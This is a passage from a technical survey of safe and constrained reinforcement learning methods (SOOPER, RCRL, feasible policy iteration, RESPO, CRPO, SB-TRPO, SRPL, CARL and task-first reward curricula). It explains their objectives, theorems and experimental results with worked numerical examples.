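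The agent plans in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 10 and the agent could safely earn 15 without a takeover, it has a reason to avoid one. A bonus for visiting uncertain parts of the environment improves the model, which reduces the safety margin and gives the agent more freedom. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending simulated episodes at the takeover, the agent continued to incur high costs in two tasks, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the prior policy.

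The performance guarantee concerns cumulative regret, the total difference in return between the best safe policy and the agent's behaviour over $N$ episodes. Wendl and colleagues prove that

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the bound on the average shortfall per episode would be ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. In fact $\Gamma$ can grow with $N$, and the shortfall is certain to disappear only if it grows slowly enough.

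This goes further than the theory behind the earlier methods. Srinivasan and colleagues prove safety during task training only for an exact critic and do not address how well the agent will perform. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers the guide but not the student, and the proof for TU-Recovery covers only a single action. SOOPER can work with an imperfect model if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. It also assumes smooth dynamics with random noise of a simple form, and a prior policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. The guarantee concerns expected total cost, so it does not rule out individual collisions.

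In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. In each task, it performed about as well as or better than every other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while SOOPER chose 60 actions per second. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five training runs and kept the measured cost under the limit. It also stayed within the limit when the prior policy was instead trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

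Wendl and colleagues criticise methods that explore safely without a reward before starting on the task, because these methods use interactions on behaviour unrelated to the task and can perform arbitrarily poorly in the meantime. SOOPER instead pursues the main reward and safe exploration together from the first episode. The criticism is strongest when there is only one task, since a guide like SaGui's can be reused for many tasks without repeating its exploration.

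Another of their experiments tested how much task knowledge the prior policy should contain. They halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. Agents either started from a policy trained on the larger goal or learned from scratch, and their fallback was either that trained policy or a simple braking rule. None of the agents that started from scratch learned the task within 200 episodes. Agents that started from the trained policy stayed within the limit with either fallback, but they learned more slowly with the braking rule.

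## Learning safety and the task at the same time

An agent that learns about the constraint and the task together needs a rule for choosing between them. Some methods make this choice in each state, and others make it once per update for the whole policy. A designer can also keep the learning rule unchanged and either give the policy better information about danger or add a reward for responding to the constraint.

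### A different objective for doomed states

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called RCRL that gives the agent one objective where it can stay safe and another where it cannot. It uses a function $\ell(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint. For a robot that must stay 20 centimetres away from obstacles, $\ell$ could be 0.2 minus the clearance in metres. The safety value of a state is the worst value of $\ell$ on the path that the policy will take from there, and like an ordinary value function it is recursive:

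$$V_\ell^\pi(s) = \max_t \ell(s_t) = \max\left\{\ell(s),\, V_\ell^\pi(s')\right\}.$$

If the clearances along the path are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 metres, the safety value of the first state is the minimum, 0.1, which means a violation lies ahead. The average clearance, 0.325 metres, would not reveal it.

A policy's feasible set contains the states where its safety value is zero or less. The largest such set is the viability kernel. Inside it, RCRL maximises the main return while keeping the safety value at or below zero. Outside it, a violation is unavoidable, so the agent only tries to minimise the worst violation. Earlier reachability methods had the agent take the safest action everywhere. Yu and colleagues argue that, within the feasible set, the agent needs the safest action only at the edge and can pursue the task elsewhere.

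The agent does not know the largest feasible set in advance, so RCRL learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. In states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier rises until it reaches a cap, and safety then dominates the objective. In feasible states, it can settle at a lower value.

A partly trained policy may also fail in states where a better one would be safe. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated emergency-braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy drove into a state where it had not yet violated a constraint but could no longer avoid doing so. After 10,000 steps, its whole path stayed safe. A policy's feasible set typically starts small because a randomly initialised network acts unpredictably, then grows during training.

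### Feasible policy iteration

In policy iteration, a classic method for ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent alternately evaluates its policy and improves it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a step that finds out where the current policy is safe. Their method, FPI, repeats three steps:

1. Policy evaluation computes the value function $V^\pi$ for the main reward.
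2. Region identification computes a feasibility function $F^\pi$, which is zero wherever the policy will never violate the constraint and positive everywhere else.
3. Region-wise policy improvement raises the value inside the feasible region and lowers the feasibility function outside it.

One suitable feasibility function is $F^\pi(s) = \gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The agent can learn it with essentially the same equation as SQRL's safety critic, but SQRL uses the critic to reject actions and FPI uses the feasibility function to select the objective. If $\mathcal{X}_\pi$ is the current feasible region and $f(s,a)$ is the next state, the new policy is

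$$\pi'(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a:\, f(s,a) \in \mathcal{X}_\pi} \left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(f(s,a))\right] & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{X}_\pi,\\[4pt] \arg\min_a F^\pi(f(s,a)) & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal{X}_\pi. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot inside the region can move to states with values of 5, 7 and 12, all for the same immediate reward. Only the first two states are in the region, so the robot moves to the one worth 7. Now suppose the robot is outside the region, and one action leads to a state three steps from a collision while another leads to a state eight steps away. With a discount of 0.9, the feasibility function is 0.73 for the first and 0.43 for the second, so the robot takes the second action.

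The region grows backwards from the states already feasible. If a state does not violate the constraint and one of its actions leads into the region, the update selects such an action and the state joins the region. In the example, once the state worth 12 has joined, the robot may move there. Satisfying the constraint can also help with the task because a larger feasible region leaves more policies to choose from, so the best return available inside it either stays the same or rises.

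Yang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics, the region never shrinks and the value never falls inside it. The feasibility function also converges geometrically to the best possible one, $F^*$:

$$\max_s \left|F^{\pi_k}(s) - F^*(s)\right| \le \gamma^k \max_s \left|F^{\pi_0}(s) - F^*(s)\right|.$$

At a discount of 0.9, this bound falls to 35 per cent of its initial size after ten iterations and to 0.5 per cent after 50. Any shortfall in the main return, measured against the best policy that stays within the initial region, shrinks at the same rate. Since any iteration can count as the first, that policy improves as the region grows. The theorem shows that an agent does not have to find the whole viability kernel before starting on the task.

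A version for larger problems, FPI-SAC, uses neural networks and treats an action as feasible if its predicted feasibility value is below 0.1. A logarithmic term penalizes actions whose values approach this threshold. Yang and colleagues tested FPI-SAC on four control tasks, starting from a grid of states from which it was possible to stay safe. FPI-SAC never violated the constraints, while four other algorithms each violated them on at least one task. CPO, for example, violated the constraint from every starting state in a lane-keeping task but had no violations on two other tasks.

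FPI-SAC's returns were between 75 and 99 per cent of the way from those of a random policy to those of a planner that approximates the best safe controller. On two tasks, another algorithm earned slightly higher returns without violations. On four Safety Gym navigation tasks, FPI-SAC had close to zero violations, and its returns were similar to or higher than those of the other algorithms. The results come from three training runs per task, and the theorems do not cover neural networks.

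### Counting all the damage outside the feasible set

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to RCRL's objective for states where a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a robot is in a forbidden area. It can leave by crossing a spot with a violation of 6, or stay where every step has a violation of 5. An agent that minimises the worst violation stays, because 5 is less than 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, however, the violations from staying add up to 50. The worst violation is also a weak learning signal, because it stays the same even if the agent removes every smaller violation.

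Their method, RESPO, minimises the discounted sum of costs in infeasible states. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the best policy for this objective returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided the discount is close enough to 1. For example, if returning has a total cost of 10 and staying has a cost of 1 per step, the total discounted cost of staying is 5 at a discount of 0.8, so the best policy stays, but 20 at a discount of 0.95, so it returns.

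FPI with the feasibility function above has a related weakness. The function depends only on the time to the first violation, so it equals 1 in every violating state, and the agent can't use it to learn how to leave those states. Yang and colleagues' theory also allows a discounted count of violations as the feasibility function, which would avoid this problem.

RESPO is meant for random environments too, where few states are perfectly safe. It learns an estimate $p(s)$ of the probability that even the safest policy will eventually violate the constraint. This probability sets the balance between the two objectives, and training minimises the average over starting states of

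$$\big(1 - p(s)\big)\left[-V(s) + \lambda V_c(s)\right] + p(s)\,V_c(s),$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $V_c$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier. With $\lambda = 5$, a state with $p = 0.2$ gives the return a weight of 0.8 and the cost a weight of 4.2, so cost counts about five times as much. At $p = 0.9$ the weights are 0.1 and 1.4, and cost counts 14 times as much.

In tests on six simulated tasks, RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the constrained methods while keeping violations low. Where another method earned more, it had several times as many violations. In a task with moving obstacles and buttons to press, for instance, RCRL earned slightly more than RESPO but had over three times the violations. When Ganai and colleagues replaced only the total cost in RESPO with the worst violation, the cumulative cost became very high, which supports their objection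 to RCRL. An ordinary Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero kept violations low but earned a reward close to zero.

### Choosing the objective for each update

CRPO, short for constraint-rectified policy optimisation, needs no map of safe and doomed states, because it switches the whole policy between the two objectives at the cost limit $d$. With $g$ and $h$ again the directions that raise the main return and lower the cost fastest, its update to the network weights $\theta$ is

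$$\theta_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \theta_k + \varepsilon\, g & \text{if } J_c(\pi_k) \le d,\\ \theta_k + \varepsilon\, h & \text{if } J_c(\pi_k) > d. \end{cases}$$

This rule is simple and has no penalty weight to tune, but it works poorly when the limit is zero. If a policy has a collision in one episode out of 100, about 63 per cent of 100-episode batches will contain at least one collision, and the agent would ignore the task in those updates even though the policy is nearly safe. In Ganai and colleagues' tests, which gave CRPO a cost limit above zero, it generally met the limit but rarely earned more reward than a Lagrangian method.

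CPO has a similar problem, which *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) demonstrates with a two-step task. The agent can stop and earn nothing, or move on to a second state, where one action earns a reward and the other incurs a cost. The best policy moves on and takes the rewarded action. With a cost limit of zero, CPO first reduces the cost as fast as it can, partly by lowering the probability of moving on, which it never raises again. If the initial policy moves on half the time, CPO can never earn more than half the best return.

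SB-TRPO, or safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, instead requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. A trust region is the set of policies close to the current one, where the agent's estimates are still reliable. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy in this region, the next policy is the one with the highest return that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\left(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\right).$$

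The main experiments used a safety bias $\beta$ of 0.75. At this value, if the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost within reach is 6, the next policy must have a cost of at most 7, and the agent can improve at the task within that limit. With $\beta = 1$, the rule is the same as CPO's. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, exact updates with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 converge to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest return among policies with that cost.

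Exact updates are impractical, so the algorithm computes one step that best improves the return, $\Delta_r$, and one that best lowers the cost, $\Delta_c$. It then takes a weighted average:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c, \qquad \mu = \frac{u + \beta w}{u + w}.$$

Here $u$ is how much the return step would change the cost, and $w$ is how much the cost step would lower it. If the return step raises the cost by 1 and the cost step lowers it by 4, then $\mu$ is 0.8 and the combined step lowers the cost by 3, which is the required 75 per cent of 4. If the return step alone lowers the cost enough, $\mu$ is zero. For small steps, this update cannot reduce the return as long as $\Delta_c$ does not conflict with the main reward's gradient.

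Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. Each algorithm had five training runs of 20 million steps. The table shows the safe reward, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. The safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. In P3O, the penalty weight rises to a fixed maximum.

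| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) | 7.1 (94%) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) | 0.23 (78%) |
| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.29 (76%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) | −0.02 (64%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.36 (52%) |
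| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) | 110 (98%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) | 94 (88%) |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these four methods to earn a clearly positive reward on every task while keeping most episodes safe. CPO was safer on three of the four push and goal tasks, but its rewards there were negative. SB-TRPO still violated the constraint in about a third of episodes on the goal tasks, a poor result for a constraint that forbids every violation. None of the 11 algorithms exceeded 93 per cent safe episodes on any push or goal task.

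Raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 made policies safer and lowered their reward almost in proportion, so the designer can use $\beta$ to balance safety against reward. In the Car Circle task, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60° to 70° away from the direction that best improves the return, while CPO's were mostly at 90° or more. This supports the explanation that CPO spends much of its training on safety alone. The experiments left out CRPO because its code was not public, so they do not compare SB-TRPO directly with the switching rule.

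### Giving the policy a forecast of danger

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing learning rule and changes what the policy receives as input. Its method, SRPL, trains a network to predict how many steps remain until the agent reaches an unsafe state. After each episode, SRPL labels every state with the actual number of steps, or with the prediction's maximum horizon if the agent never reached an unsafe state. The network predicts a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities along with the usual state.

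For example, suppose similar states led to a collision three steps later in a quarter of past episodes and to no collision in the rest. The forecast would assign 25 per cent to three steps and 75 per cent to the horizon. A single risk score could not distinguish this from a more likely collision further away. The forecast also uses experience from many earlier policies, so it changes less abruptly than a safety critic trained only on the current policy's behaviour.

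Mani and colleagues designed SRPL to prevent excessive caution. They suggest that penalties early in training lead the agent to treat all states as dangerous, so it stops exploring before it can learn otherwise. They tested this in a grid world where an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. Each episode used one of four maps, chosen at random, so the agent could not rely on one memorised route. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty, and only reaching the goal gave a reward.

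An ordinary agent learned low values for every state. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps, and it rarely reached the goal. A second agent also received the distance from each square to the nearest water. It learned low values next to the water and high values further away, continued to explore and found the best policy. Both agents faced the same penalty, so this is unusually direct evidence that an agent can become inactive because it cannot tell which states are dangerous. But the second agent received the true distances, so the experiment does not show how useful a learned forecast would be.

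The main experiments used forecasts learned without prior data. Mani and colleagues added them to several algorithms, including CPO and CRPO, and tested these on turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it, driving in traffic, and two Safety Gym navigation tasks. The costs and pen drops in the table are from training.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with forecast | CRPO | CRPO with forecast |
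|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 7,893 | 8,800 |
| Pen | Drops | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Driving | Success rate | 9% | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| Driving | Total cost | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| Reaching a goal | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 | 7.49 | 10.49 |
| Reaching a goal | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Pressing buttons | Return | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.47 | 3.12 |
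| Pressing buttons | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

The forecast improved every result in the table, but usually helped the task more than safety. On the goal task, CPO's return rose by 86 per cent, while its cost fell by only 7 per cent. This is consistent with the forecast reducing unnecessary caution. Returns varied considerably between the five training runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The forecast also helped substantially when the agent learned from camera images, where CPO's return on the goal task rose from 2.5 to 8.1 and its cost per 100 steps fell from 2.0 to 1.7.

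Mani and colleagues also tried other kinds of safety information. A single estimate of the current policy's risk did not help CPO, probably because its cost critic already contained this information. A forecast trained only on the current policy's behaviour helped, but less than one trained on experience from many policies. They then reused a forecast from the button task on the goal task without further training. The agent learned faster than plain CPO but ended with lower performance than an agent whose forecast was trained on the goal task. Continuing to train the transferred forecast closed this gap.

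### Rewarding a language model for responding to constraints

A language model can ignore a constraint even when the prompt states it clearly. *CARL* adds a reward that depends on how much the constraints change the model's output. The model first writes a plan $y$ from the full prompt $x$. It then processes a copy of the prompt without the constraints, $x_{\setminus C}$, to find out how likely the same plan would have been. The extra reward is the divergence between the two distributions:

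$$R_{\text{CA}}(x,y) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\right].$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a plan for a trip to Lyon without driving. If the word "train" has a probability of 0.6 with the constraint in the prompt and 0.2 without it, the log-ratio for that word is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The word "Lyon" may be equally likely either way, so it adds nothing to the extra reward. The total reward is 1 for a valid plan or 0 for an invalid one, plus 0.001 times the extra reward.

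The extra reward measures how sensitive the model is to the constraint, not whether it complies. A model that became more likely to suggest driving because the prompt mentioned the constraint would also earn the extra reward. Only the task reward teaches the model to respond in the right direction. CARL's side goal therefore differs from a cost, which always falls when the agent violates the constraint less.

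The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, with and without the extra reward. On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning problems, the share of plans that met every constraint rose from 2.2 per cent before training to 45.0 per cent with the task reward alone and 56.1 per cent with CARL. The extra reward accounts for about 11 of the 54 percentage points gained, or 20 of the 180 test problems. On BlocksWorld, where the model plans how to rearrange blocks, accuracy was 73.8 per cent with the task reward alone and 77.2 per cent with CARL. On a test of planning with software tools, the gain was less than one point.

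Ablations on BlocksWorld suggest that the benefit comes specifically from the constraints. Removing the goal from the second prompt instead of the constraints gave an accuracy of 70.4 per cent, lower than with no extra reward. Comparing the two sets of probabilities by a plain difference or an absolute difference gave similar accuracy (76.6 and 76.0 per cent), but a squared difference made training collapse, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent.

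CARL also helped a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. When trained on the task reward alone, this model never produced a valid plan, so its reward was always zero and it could not learn. CARL's extra reward varied even between failed plans, and with it the model gradually learned to plan. Auxiliary goals are supposed to help in this way when the main reward is sparse.

### When an estimate is wrong

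FPI and RESPO depend on identifying the states from which the agent can stay safe, and they can err in either direction. If they treat a state as feasible when a violation is unavoidable, the agent pursues the task when it should be limiting the damage. FPI-SAC allows this by design. With its threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.99, it counts a state as feasible even if a violation is certain, as long as the violation is at least 230 steps away. Yang and colleagues justify the threshold by assuming that an agent that can avoid violations for long enough can avoid them for ever.

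The opposite error makes the agent too cautious. If the feasibility function wrongly marks a safe gap between two chairs as infeasible, an FPI agent avoids the gap and so collects little of the experience that could correct the mistake.

Ganai and colleagues produced this kind of caution, along with low reward, by making RESPO learn its estimate of $p$ too fast or too slowly. Normally the estimate changes more slowly than the policy but faster than the Lagrange multiplier. When the estimate changed too fast, it reflected the failures of the current policy instead of those of the safest one, so states that a better policy could have handled looked infeasible. When it changed too slowly, the multiplier could become very large before the estimate was accurate.

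CRPO and SB-TRPO avoid these errors because they need only the average cost and its gradient, but estimates of both are unreliable when violations are rare. A policy that collides in one episode out of 100 will have no collisions in about 82 per cent of 20-episode batches. In those batches the measured cost gradient is zero, so both algorithms train on the main reward alone although the policy is still unsafe. Wagner and colleagues attribute some of the remaining violations to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use. SB-TRPO also always minimises cost, so it does not suit a designer who wants to allow a specific positive amount.

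SRPL needs only a record of when the agent reached an unsafe state, but its forecast has a limited horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in danger. The start of the track looks safe because the danger is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer avoid it. This kind of error may do less harm in SRPL than in FPI, because the forecast is only an input and the underlying algorithm still learns directly from the costs.

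CARL needs no cost signal, but it requires knowing which words in the prompt state the constraints. Some tasks list them separately. For the tool-use test, the researchers had another language model rewrite each request without its constraints, which could also remove part of the goal. When they deliberately removed part of the goal along with the constraints on BlocksWorld, accuracy fell to 71.2 per cent, so separating the constraints badly can be worse than using no extra reward.

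## When learning the task first works better

An agent trained only to stay safe needs another incentive to move, which is why SaGui gave its guide a novelty reward and SQRL gave its agent an easier task. Task-first training avoids this problem because the agent can already do the task when the penalty begins. The strongest evidence for this order comes from two papers from Chalmers University of Technology, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) and *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026). Both trained simulated robots on the task alone, then added reward terms for how the robot should move, such as smoothly or with little effort.

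### The two-stage reward curriculum

The 2026 method splits the reward into two parts and balances them with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ is the main reward and $r_{\text{aux}}$ scores the robot's behaviour. Dividing the combined reward by $1-w$ gives $r_{\text{base}} + \frac{w}{1-w}\,r_{\text{aux}}$ and does not change which policy is best. If $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the negative of a cost, this is the penalised reward with a penalty weight of $w/(1-w)$. The experiments used final values of $w$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which correspond to penalty weights of 1/3, 1 and 3.

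Training starts with $w = 0$. The algorithm fits a line to the recent values of the main reward and begins the second stage when the slope drops below 0.001, which means the agent has stopped improving. The slope is also low before the agent has learned anything, so the average reward must exceed 1.5 times that of a random policy too. The weight $w$ then rises linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps.

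The agent keeps its experience from the first stage. Each stored step contains the main reward and the behaviour score, and the algorithm recalculates the total reward with the current weight $w$. For example, a step with a main reward of 0.6 and a behaviour score of −0.2 has a total reward of 0.6 at first, 0.5 when $w$ reaches 0.125 and 0.4 when it reaches 0.25.

The 2024 method adds the behavioural terms at full strength in a single step, once the critic's estimate of the policy's value has stayed above a fixed threshold for long enough. Freitag and colleagues list the threshold as a limitation because it determines whether and when the second stage begins.

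The exact timing of the switch seems to matter little. In tests on five tasks for the 2026 paper, switching after 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as the automatic rules. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well, but still better than training on the full reward from the start. Changing the reward instantly worked almost as well as changing it gradually, although *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes can disturb what the critic is learning. Freitag and colleagues had expected the difference to be small because the main reward remains part of the full reward.

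### Where the gains came from

The 2026 paper compared the curriculum with the same algorithm trained on the full reward from the start. In four simulated robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3, it added penalties for effort, jerk and abrupt changes in commands. With a final weight of 0.25, the curriculum raised the average success rate on these tasks from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. For a mobile robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, average success over the three final weights rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. In 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as running and swimming, the average main reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594 and the full reward from 0.637 to 0.690.

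The table shows the full reward on the ManiSkill3 tasks for two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with curriculum | SAC | SAC with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube with a tool | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Stand a peg upright | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Pull a cube | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Pick up a cube | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The net gain in full reward came entirely from the tool task, because the gains and losses on the other three cancel out. Success must have risen on those three as well. The baseline averaged 62.1 per cent success across the four tasks, so even if it never succeeded with the tool, it succeeded at most 83 per cent of the time on the others, compared with at least 96 per cent for the curriculum. The curriculum therefore seems to have increased success on some tasks, but with more effort or rougher movement.

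Over all 17 tasks and both algorithms, the curriculum raised the full reward in 21 of 34 comparisons, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in three. In a task where a robot finger turns a hinged object to a target, the curriculum lowered the reward with both algorithms. Its largest gain in the Control Suite was on a task where the finger keeps an object spinning. SAC's reward there rose from 0.44 to 0.83, and the 2024 paper found a similarly large improvement.

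The main results in the 2026 paper come from only three training runs each, and those in the 2024 paper from four. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of runs affects uncertainty on their own set of safety tasks. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average score, compared with 22 per cent for five runs. *CRAX* uses different tasks and algorithms, so these figures are only a rough guide, but many of the smaller differences between Freitag and colleagues' methods could be due to chance.

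With a final weight of 0.75, success on the ManiSkill3 tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. One possible reason is that the full reward is then higher for doing nothing. Suppose a policy that completes the task earns a main reward of 0.8 per step and a behaviour score of −0.4, while a motionless arm earns 0.1 and 0. At a weight of 0.25, the active policy scores higher (0.5 against 0.075), but at 0.75 it scores lower (−0.1 against 0.025). The order of training affects which policy the agent finds, but it doesn't change which policy scores higher under the final reward. Freitag and colleagues ran into this problem with the mobile robot. SAC learned the task less well when the second stage also reduced the reward for reaching the goal, so they kept that reward at full strength throughout.

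### Pretrained networks and stored experience

The two papers give conflicting explanations for why the first stage helps. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues tested TD3 on three tasks, resetting either the network weights or the stored experience at the switch to the second stage. Resetting the weights substantially reduced performance, while deleting the experience had little effect. They concluded that the main benefit came from the pretrained network.

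The 2026 paper calls reusing experience critical for stable training, but its evidence for this is weak. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with SAC on two tasks, with only two runs each. Deleting the experience made the reward more variable, and resetting the weights briefly disrupted training, but the agent's final performance was similar in both cases. They point out that the penalty rises slowly, so the agent can refill its memory while still mostly pursuing the task.

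The gradual change may also explain why resetting the weights did less harm in the 2026 paper. A reset network could relearn the task under almost the same reward as before, with the old experience still available. In the 2024 paper, a reset network faced the full penalty immediately. The papers also used different algorithms, so this explanation is uncertain. Neither paper reset the weights and deleted the experience in the same run, which would have shown whether either one is enough by itself.

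### Constraints that doing nothing satisfies

Most of the terms Freitag and colleagues added have little to do with accidents. A motionless robot arm uses no effort and has no jerk, so it satisfies these terms perfectly. Penalising every movement pushes the agent towards this inactive policy from its first step, long before it succeeds at the task. The mobile robot's target-speed term is an exception, since a stationary robot scores about −0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

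A humanoid cannot avoid falling by doing nothing, because it collapses when its motors are off. It has to learn to balance whatever its task is. If a fall ends the episode, a humanoid that cannot balance also gathers very little experience of walking. Constraints differ in whether doing nothing satisfies them and in whether a violation ends the attempt.

| Constraint | Does doing nothing satisfy it? | Does a violation end the attempt? |
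|---|---|---|
| Low effort or jerk | Yes | No |
| No collisions with fixed obstacles | Yes | Sometimes |
| No falls while walking | No | Usually |

Both papers state, without giving figures, that penalising collisions "mainly hinders exploration" and does not lead to better final policies. In their environment a collision ends the episode, so a robot that crashes loses the reward for reaching the goal, which already discourages crashes. An extra penalty would matter more for a delivery robot that could knock someone over and still complete its delivery.

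Freitag and colleagues also had to prevent the opposite problem, in which the robot does better by crashing. If the robot lost 0.5 on every step, driving for 100 steps to a goal worth 10 would give it a total of −40, while crashing on the first step would give it −0.5. They therefore let the behavioural terms range from −1 to 1, and a well-behaved robot gains reward by continuing to drive.

Another experiment in the 2024 paper tested whether any of the behavioural terms helped the mobile robot learn the task. The robot trained for 300,000 steps on the main reward, with or without terms for speed, acceleration and staying on a planned path. Every added term lowered the success rate. This is direct evidence that a side goal can hinder early learning, but the experiment did not include collisions.

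These experiments compare task-first training with training on everything from the start. Neither paper trained an agent on the constraint first. With only an effort penalty to learn from, an agent would probably learn to do as little as possible. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found something similar in language-model agents that carry out computer tasks. When they trained agents only on penalties for forbidden actions, task success fell to zero in every run.

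However, penalties from the start worked well when Li and Shi combined them with a reward for completing the task. In tests where agents typed commands into a real computer system, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode and productive actions rose from about four to 13. The agents completed about a tenth of the tasks with or without penalties. These penalties apply to specific actions, such as deleting a database, so an agent can avoid being penalized without becoming inactive. In their other tests, agents reliably achieved high success with few violations only if Li and Shi also rewarded compliant actions and gave the agents a few demonstrations. A designer may not need to delay a penalty if it is specific enough and the agent knows what to do instead.

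### Task-first training with limits on cost

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) tested task-first training with explicit constraints in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their small grid, an agent must cross a cold river but may spend at most five steps in the water, and the shortest crossing takes exactly five. When the limit applied from the start, CPO and a Lagrangian method both learned to stay at the starting position. When the limit was loose at first and gradually tightened, both found the crossing. Standing still satisfies this constraint, so the result fits the pattern in Freitag and colleagues' experiments.

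A loose limit permits more violations during training. If the limit falls steadily from 25 to 5 over 1,000 episodes, the agent may incur a total cost of about 15,000, compared with 5,000 under the strict limit. Shperberg and colleagues therefore recommend the method for simulators and other settings where violations during training are acceptable. They also show a map where a loose limit might be harmful, because the agent may enter only one river square. The agent would probably learn a short route through the water first and then have to abandon it for a long way round.

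Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, adjust the cost limit to the agent's current ability. In their setting, an episode earns a reward only if its total cost is within the limit, so an agent early in training almost never earns a reward under a strict limit. Their method picks the tightest limit under which the current policy still reaches a chosen level of reward. For example, if an agent reaches its goal in eight of 20 attempts and the designer wants at least five of them to count, the limit is the fifth-lowest cost among the successes, or the final limit if that is looser. The paper also uses the method to shorten a language model's answers to mathematics questions, another task where doing nothing satisfies the constraint, since an empty answer is within any length limit.

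The same order can work when the first stage produces behaviour that would be dangerous on a real machine. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), a simulated humanoid first learned to stand up from the floor with only weak penalties on its movements. It stood up in under a second, which was too violent for real hardware. The researchers slowed the motion to eight seconds and trained a second policy to follow it under strong penalties. Strong penalties at the outset might have kept the robot from ever getting up, because it could avoid them by lying still.

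In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), Ni, Li and colleagues trained agents on a task before training them to avoid collisions. Three simulated agents learned to cover three landmarks, first with no minimum distance between agents, then with a minimum of 0.25 and finally 0.3. Coming too close ended the episode. The agents finished the task more often and collided less than agents trained with an earlier reward design. But that design used different rewards and did not end episodes after a collision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the task first. A penalty ten times larger than necessary prevented collisions but made the agents fail at the task more often.

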